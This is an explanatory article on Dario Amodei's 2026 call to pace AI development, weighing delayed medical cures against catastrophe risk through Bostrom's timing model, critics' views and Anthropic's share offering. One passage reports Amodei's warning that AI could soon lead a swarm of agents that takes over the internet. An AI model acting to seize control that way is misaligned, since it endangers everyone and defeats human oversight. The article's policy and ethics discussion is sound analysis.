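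Nvidia told Lichtenberg that Amodei was "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", meaning he wanted rules favoring his own company over developers who release their models freely. Anthropic replied that he had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that the transparency standard he supported would apply to Anthropic too.

Huang's original charge is weak, because neither he nor Nvidia produced a statement of Amodei saying this. Nvidia's version is harder to dismiss, because a large company can usually afford to comply with new rules more easily than a small one, whatever its reasons for supporting them. Nvidia had its own interest in the dispute, since Amodei wanted the US government to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The death of Amodei's father doesn't affect who would gain from either policy.

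### From warning to pacing

In 2025 Amodei did not want to slow AI down. He said he was warning about its risks "so that we don't have to slow down", because companies that invested in safety early enough could keep going. But he said he would want to "slow down a lot" if models advanced by a few years while alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, did not improve. He doubted that one company could achieve much by slowing down alone, since its competitors and China would carry on.

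Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026. Choe (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, reported his warning that within 6 to 12 months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Amodei argued that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. Anthropic had already started on one part of his plan, but the other parts required agreement among companies and governments, including authoritarian ones.

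The call came days after two Anthropic employees announced their resignations. Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton, who had worked on safety, described colleagues who felt trapped because they feared that less conscientious people would take over if their companies stopped, and that they themselves might take part in enormous harm if the companies continued.

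Slowing down would also give governments time to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

So by September 2026 the doomer label was partly right, because Amodei wanted to slow AI development, but he still rejected the idea that nobody can build AI safely. In 2025 he had called the arguments for that idea "gobbledygook". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes his September essay, in which he wrote that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He called Anthropic's approach a "middle way".

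At the Nasdaq, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He named no date or maximum delay, so the promise, taken literally, sets no limit on how long patients might have to wait.

In practice he seems to have something much milder in mind. In Huamani's fuller version of his driving comparison, the old speed was 60 miles an hour, so Anthropic's 90 is still faster than before, though far below the possible 200. A distance that takes one year at 200 takes 2.2 years at 90 and 3.3 years at 60, so a patient waiting for a cure would get it later than at full speed but earlier than at the old pace. These figures are only an illustration, but Huamani also reports that the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. "Pacing" can therefore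 mean speeding up by less than one could, which is a much smaller sacrifice than the word suggests, and possibly a much smaller gain in safety.

### When slowing down saves lives

The case against pacing can start from the father's story itself:

1. When a treatment arrives a year later, some patients die who would have lived.
2. More powerful AI will bring treatments sooner.
3. Pacing delays more powerful AI.
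4. Therefore pacing costs lives.

Amodei accepts the first two steps, and the third is true by definition. But the conclusion is only that pacing has a cost. It is still the better choice if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm from postponing cures:

(p₀ − p₁) × N > D × L

Here p₀ is the chance of an AI catastrophe without pacing, p₁ is the chance with it, and N is the number of people the catastrophe would kill. D is the delay in years, and L is the number of lives that AI's treatments would save each year.

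Suppose AI would save 10 million lives a year, roughly the number of people who now die of cancer annually, and pacing delays this by one year. The delay would then cause 10 million deaths. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that the extra year lowers its chance from 5 percent to 4 percent. Pacing would then prevent 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million, deaths on average, eight times as many as it causes. The deaths prevented and caused would be equal if pacing lowered the risk by only 0.125 percentage points.

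| Assumptions | Lives lost to a year's delay | Average number of lives saved by lower risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 million | 80 million | Pacing |
| AI would prevent all deaths, about 60 million a year | 60 million | 80 million | Pacing |
| The catastrophe would kill 100 million people | 10 million | 1 million | Full speed |
| Pacing lowers the risk by 0.1 points instead of 1 | 10 million | 8 million | Full speed |

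The size of the possible catastrophe matters most. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone needs only a tiny reduction in risk to favor a year's delay, while someone who expects accidents on the scale of a war or a pandemic needs a large one. People have to estimate p₀ and p₁ by judgment, because nobody can measure them the way a trial measures a cure rate. Amodei evidently believes they are far apart, since he told the Nasdaq audience that there was "a gigantic difference" between how AI will go with little attention to safety and with an obsession with it.

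The example probably overstates the harm done by pacing. A company that delays its next model can still let scientists use the current one, and drugs already in human trials are not delayed. Only treatments that researchers could not have found without the stronger model arrive a full year late.

It may also overstate the benefit. If Anthropic slows down and its competitors don't, patients lose little because the competitors' models can still help find cures, but the risk hardly falls either. Pacing would save 80 million lives in this example only if nearly everyone building such systems took part, which is why so much of Amodei's September plan depends on other companies and governments.

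The benefits and harms of caution also fall on different people. Everyone alive benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, but people who are already seriously ill, as Riccardo Amodei was in 2006, are harmed if treatments come later.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a serious subject, has done a much more elaborate version of this calculation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Everyone now alive will eventually die, and superintelligence might prevent that.

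He considers only what is good for people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises their average life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe is above about 97 percent. The arithmetic is short. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is about how long they would live if they kept a healthy young adult's low risk of death. Launching then increases life expectancy if

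(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97 percent.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. He allows for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous, and for people who care less about years in the distant future or get less out of each additional year of healthy life. Such people value a very long life less, so they should accept less risk to get it. He still finds that high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off favors an even earlier launch.

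Bostrom finds that, under many of the assumptions he tries, the best strategy is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He sums this up in the abstract as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). But he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

Accepting a high risk to build superintelligence is consistent with recommending a pause, because deciding whether to build it at all is different from deciding whether to launch it today or next year. Even if AI would prevent all deaths, about 60 million people, or 0.75 percent of the population, would die during a one-year wait. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. Researchers might achieve this easily just before launch, when they can test the actual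 system. Once another year would lower the risk by less than that, waiting would lose more lives than it saves.

This gives Amodei's middle way some support, though Bostrom would pause mainly at the end, once the system exists. Amodei promised to pace training as well as deployment, which also delays the system's creation. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, publicized the paper months before Amodei called for a slowdown. In his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) wrote that pausing might make sense "at the very end of the exponential" but was risky. He also quoted Bostrom's line that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", a reversal of the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

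Much of the criticism was that hardly anyone would accept a deal that killed 97 percent of humanity to give the remaining 3 percent much longer lives. The defense is that the paper's simplest model calculates only average life expectancy and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. That is a fair reading of the paper, but the objection still matters for anyone who wants to use the result as advice, because average life expectancy can rise enormously even if almost everyone dies.

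A more basic objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations. Extinction would prevent every later human life, while a few years' delay would hardly affect them. Bostrom himself argued in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he cautioned that it left out factors important to choosing the best timeline overall. He reaches opposite conclusions in the two papers because only the 2003 one counts future generations. The story of Amodei's father is about people alive now, so it fits the 2026 calculation better.

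The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient chooses a dangerous operation and bears the risk, but a few AI companies would be choosing for 8 billion people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the surprising result that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. But it adds that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks. That is a reason to worry about leaving the decision to a handful of executives, however sincerely they want to cure disease.

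### Full speed or no risk at all

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen takes the argument that delaying AI delays cures much further than Amodei. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. On this view, a death like Riccardo's is a reason not to slow AI at all. The argument has some force, because people are certain to die of disease next year, while an AI catastrophe may never happen.

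But an AI catastrophe would also kill people, and anyone concerned about saving lives has to count those deaths too. Andreessen can favor full speed because he considers the risk negligible. He has argued that AI has no desires and so will not decide to kill anyone. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how large the risk is, which a story about late treatment cannot settle.

Amodei has also suggested that caution could bring the benefits sooner. According to TechSpot, he said in the November investor video that the company that "gets the risks right" would also have society's permission to build the benefits. If a serious accident led governments to shut down AI laboratories for five years, patients would lose more time than from a year of pacing. The argument is plausible, but it works only if pacing prevents such an accident, and one company's caution may not prevent an accident at a competitor.

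The opposite criticism is that no cure could justify the risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" under present circumstances and criticizes both Bostrom and Amodei. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes that whether he lives to 65 depends more on Amodei than on almost anyone else. He wrote this when Bostrom's paper was still new, probably months before Amodei called for a slowdown, so calling Amodei an accelerationist may be less accurate now.

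Amodei had already answered a similar objection from Kantrowitz, who asked whether his desire for impact might lead him to underestimate the problem of control. Amodei denied that he was simply taking a 5 or 10 percent chance of disaster. He called AI development "a multi-step game", in which Anthropic tests each model more intensively than the last and becomes more cautious as the danger grows. He saw no evidence that controlling the technology was impossible.

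This is a reasonable answer if Anthropic really would stop when a test went badly, because deciding after each step whether to continue is less risky than committing to everything at once. But it depends on someone noticing the danger in time and being willing to give up the money. It also does not satisfy people who think that even a small risk of killing everyone is too large for a private company to take. They see a cure that comes a few years late as a terrible loss, but one that humanity can survive.

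### Promises of cures and the share offering

On 15 August 2026, three months before the listing, Amodei posted a series of messages on X about the public's distrust of AI companies. According to Constantin, he wrote that the most accurate criticism of the companies, including Anthropic, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He also called talk of curing cancer a cliché and wrote that most people thought it was deceptive.

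Amodei denied that his warnings had been disproportionately negative, citing his optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and blamed much of the distrust on decades of skepticism about corporations. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reported that he also supported a central AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry polices its brokers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that the answer was to make AI widely available.

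Twelve weeks later, in the investor video, he forecast that cancer, Alzheimer's and other major diseases would be gone in less than a decade. The video doesn't strictly contradict the posts, since he could believe both that AI will cure cancer and that repeating the claim persuades nobody. But after saying in August that only results would win people over, he made investors a bigger promise in November, before he had the results. The Nasdaq speech, with its caveat about early results, was closer to the posts.

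The timing made Amodei easy to criticize. In *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, Émile Torres (2026) calls his talk of curing disease a marketing strategy that conceals a plan to replace humanity with "posthuman" successors. Torres's evidence is a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* about giving people control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. Amodei published that essay under his own name two years earlier and cited it again in August, so it is poor evidence of concealment. Wanting people to control their own biology is also very different from wanting to replace them.

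Torres is more persuasive on the promises. In another video that Torres quotes, Amodei said curing these diseases might take "five years, ten years, fifteen years, I don't know exactly", which is much less confident than "less than a decade". He also said Anthropic would try to do it "as fast as we can". This can fit with pacing if he meant using safe models quickly, but an investor could easily hear a promise of speed while a worried citizen hears a promise of restraint.

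Others made the complaint more broadly. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) describes the company's history as a parable of "hubris presenting itself as morality". Huamani reported that critics question why Anthropic dwells on the dangers of AI while presenting itself as the solution. *Saturday Night Live* had joked about the same contradiction in September, in a mock interview where Jane Wickline, playing Amodei, ended by saying, "I urge you to urge me to stop." On the day of the listing, a protester carried a sign with that line outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco.

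The story about his father is less open to this charge than the forecast in the video. Amodei had told it more than a year before the listing, in answer to a journalist's question. By the time he told it at the Nasdaq, Anthropic had already set the offer price, so the story could not increase the amount it raised. The video came out before the price was set and could have influenced it. But a moving story about his father could still help the company's reputation and share price, and the founders had kept most of their shares. Amodei could have been sincere about his father and also have known that the story would help Anthropic.

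Whether Anthropic keeps the pacing promise will be better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than the story. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors would have reason to apply pressure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission, can appoint four of its seven directors. But the seven founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and won a majority of the shareholders' votes. Amodei told the Nasdaq audience that the listing had put the company in a stronger financial position and "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". More money makes a delay easier to afford, but with a public share price, employees and outside investors can immediately see what the delay costs.

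### Reaction to the father passage

Very little reaction to the passage about Amodei's father has been published. Singh's article in the Indian publication Open Magazine is the only substantial response, and the only other article that covers the passage in any detail, a report on the medical claims, appeared in the same magazine. Huamani's account of the day for the Associated Press mentions the pacing promise, the founders' wealth and the protest sign, but not the father.

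Singh responds sympathetically, writing that three or four years may seem quick to a scientist looking back on a career, but that "a family can lose someone in that gap". He judges Anthropic by how much time it saves scientists, which addresses only the urgent half of Amodei's message. By that measure alone, any delay for safety would count against the company.

None of the critics quoted here objects to the passage itself. Torres, Elghandour and most of the others who accused Amodei of salesmanship did so before the speech, in response to the investor video. Haggstrom and Bostrom's other critics argued about how to weigh cures against catastrophe in general. Huang does not appear to have responded to the story, in 2025 or since.
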